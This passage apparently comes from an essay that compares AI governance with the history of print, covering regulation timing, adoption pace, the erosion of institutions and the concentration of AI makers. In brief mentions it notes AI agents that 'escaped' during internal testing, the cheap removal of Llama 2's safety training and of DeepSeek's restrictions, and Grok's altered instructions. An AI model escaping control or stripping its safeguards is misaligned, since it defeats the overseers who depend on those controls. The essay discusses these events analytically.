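The first version of an institution may be poor. The libel ruling of 1605 let courts punish true statements, and defendants in criminal libel cases could not use truth as a defence until 1843. The last two steps in the table are only plans or proposals. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to reach that agreement.

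The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported in December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

AI has certainly spread faster than print. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimate that western Europe's printers had produced about 12.6 million books by 1500, after half a century, or roughly one for every five people. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users after two months, and more than a billion people now use AI. But AI rules are not obviously late if we compare how widely each technology was used when its rules arrived. The historian David Cressy estimated that about 45 per cent of English men and 25 per cent of women could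 sign their names in the 1710s, when copyright was new. Perhaps one person in eight was using AI when the EU got its powers over it.

The wooden hand press of 1710 worked much as Gutenberg's had, so Parliament was making law for a machine that everyone understood. The European Commission, by contrast, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the first duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, which is longer than the thirteen months between the two Remote Labor Index scores. Some lawyers also argue, as The Next Web reported in October, that the Act's research exemption covers companies' internal tests. If they are right, the Act, which regulates products, did not apply to the agents that escaped before they were sold.

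Makrehchi suggests a way to tell whether such delays matter. The familiar kind of governance is working if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, but not if harm grows faster than oversight. The test is sensible, but it needs reliable counts of incidents, and few laws yet require companies to report them.

### Will AI spread at an ordinary pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think societies have more time than the number of AI users suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work, which is slow. Factories took about forty years to benefit from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. Air traffic control in many places still relies on technology from the middle of the last century. Narayanan and Kapoor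 also cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it helped with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

They therefore doubt that AI systems could quickly improve themselves into superintelligence. Most of the obstacles to building and using such systems lie outside the software, so better designs wouldn't remove them. In a later guide to the essay, they denied that "normal" meant harmless, as some readers had assumed. They expect AI to have large social effects that nobody can predict from the technology alone, as cars and social media did, so they want societies to become more resilient to surprises.

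Farrell also quotes critics who accept much of this but dislike the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet, worries that the word implies AI will behave as understandably as earlier technologies did. The journalist Ezra Klein points out that nobody knows how growing up with constant access to these systems will affect children.

The slow pace also applies more to organisations than to individuals. Pupils could paste their homework into a chatbot without waiting for their schools to change, and researchers could submit large numbers of papers to arXiv without waiting for universities to reorganise their departments.

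Agents might shorten the wait inside companies as well, since giving a job to an agent can take no more reorganisation than hiring a freelancer. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a job, an agent costs $10, and checking its work takes $100 of somebody's time. If the agent fails, the client still has to pay the freelancer. Trying the agent first costs $110, so it saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 22 per cent of the time ($110 divided by $500). On average, the client loses about $98 a job at a 2.5 per cent success rate and saves about $97 at 41.3 per cent.

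With these invented prices, a company could sensibly ignore agents for years and then adopt them within months. Anthropic's comparison put two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 per cent, just below the threshold. The cost of checking matters most. In air traffic control, a mistake can kill people and may be hard to spot in advance, so checking could easily cost more than the work itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the pace of adoption there.

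### Could AI wear down the institutions that would control it?

Courts, parliaments, guilds and learned societies made the rules for print, and presses did not take over their work. People are now giving AI some of the work of judges, officials and teachers. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that this is "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. Their argument applies even if everybody keeps a job, unlike Kulveit and colleagues' argument about lost bargaining power.

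Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as medicine. A hospital is an organisation that puts those norms into practice. It needs people with expertise, a hierarchy in which somebody answers for each decision, and colleagues who know one another well enough to disagree. Hartzog and Silbey base their case on "affordances", the uses that a thing's design encourages, such as lifting a coffee mug. They argue that AI encourages people to hand over skilled tasks, so expertise fades. It also speeds up decisions by removing chances to object. And people who consult a machine spend less time with colleagues, so they lose their sense of common purpose.

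Hartzog and Silbey say this happens even when AI works as its makers intend, which makes the damage close to an inherent result of using it. They discuss Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson's proposal for using AI safely in government offices. It would keep human responsibility clear, let staff verify that the system works, and keep AI out of places where it would harm the office's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that people under pressure to save time and money would stick to these conditions.

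In *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*, whose abstract appears in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the law school dean Andrew Perlman objects that the original paper compares AI with courts and universities as they ought to be. In practice, somebody who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman disclosed that Claude helped draft the reply. Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admired the original paper but wanted the word "generative" in its title, because its criticisms concern current systems and not every AI that someone might build.

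Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell in April 2026, sees it partly as a dispute about method. Perlman weighs harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey treat the possible loss as so great and so permanent that caution should come first. Horwitz also thinks the decay began before AI, and that AI is speeding it up. In 2020 *The New York Times* pushed out its opinion editor after a revolt by reporters, who by the paper's own rules had no say over his pages.

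The experiments with hint-giving chatbots count against Hartzog and Silbey's phrase "death sentence", because how much expertise students lost depended at least partly on the chatbot's design. Their claim about temptation is better supported, since most people in one of those experiments simply asked for the answer. They don't measure how often institutions got worse after adopting AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI destroys institutions or does them lasting but survivable harm.

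Refusing AI has a downside too. Evans and colleagues imagine the US Securities and Exchange Commission sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading firms that collude through AI. A regulator in that position may be unable to do its job without AI, but may lose some of its expertise by using it.

### Few makers, many users

Writing needs no workshop, and printing soon spread to many independent ones. By contrast, the strongest public AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Makrehchi finds that in earlier waves of computing, too, use spread widely while production stayed concentrated.

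Farrell and colleagues connect this to an old conflict between the people who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but each wants a bigger share of the money. Farrell and colleagues expect the conflict to be especially sharp with large models, which take in everyone's work at once and belong to very few owners.

Restriction and misuse are both easier when only a few companies make AI systems. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its systems, a ban no London printer could have enforced. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Somebody at xAI had to change only one text to do this, whereas a censor in Venice had to frighten dozens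 of printers one by one.

If each AI maker independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a safety rule in a given year, there is a 77 per cent chance that all the makers in a market of five keep it. In a market of 200, the chance is less than one in 25,000. If 5 per cent is instead the chance that an owner slants what the models tell people, and the makers in each market have equal shares of users, an average of 5 per cent of users get slanted answers in both markets. But with five makers, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least a fifth of all users get them in the same year. With 200, at least forty owners would have to slant their models in the same year, which would almost never happen. Having fewer makers therefore leaves the average level of abuse unchanged but makes the worst cases much larger.

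Open-weight models are harder for their makers to control. The makers publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change a copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within a month of the model's release in January 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version without that restriction. People can remove safeguards in the same way. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

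The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leaders. A rule that binds only the leading companies would therefore delay a dangerous ability by about that long. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because they think it would fail and partly because each holder would become a single point of failure. They would rather strengthen defences, for instance by using AI to find software flaws before attackers do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi argue that power will be less centralised if small, cheap models can do most of what the big ones do than if the big ones keep a decisive lead.

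Even open weights give people somewhat less control than a press gave a printer. A printer who bought a press in 1500 could use it to print books written later, and a good carpenter could build another press. People who download a model can run and modify it for as long as the hardware lasts, but they will probably depend on a large company for a much better one, and that company can stop publishing its weights at any time.
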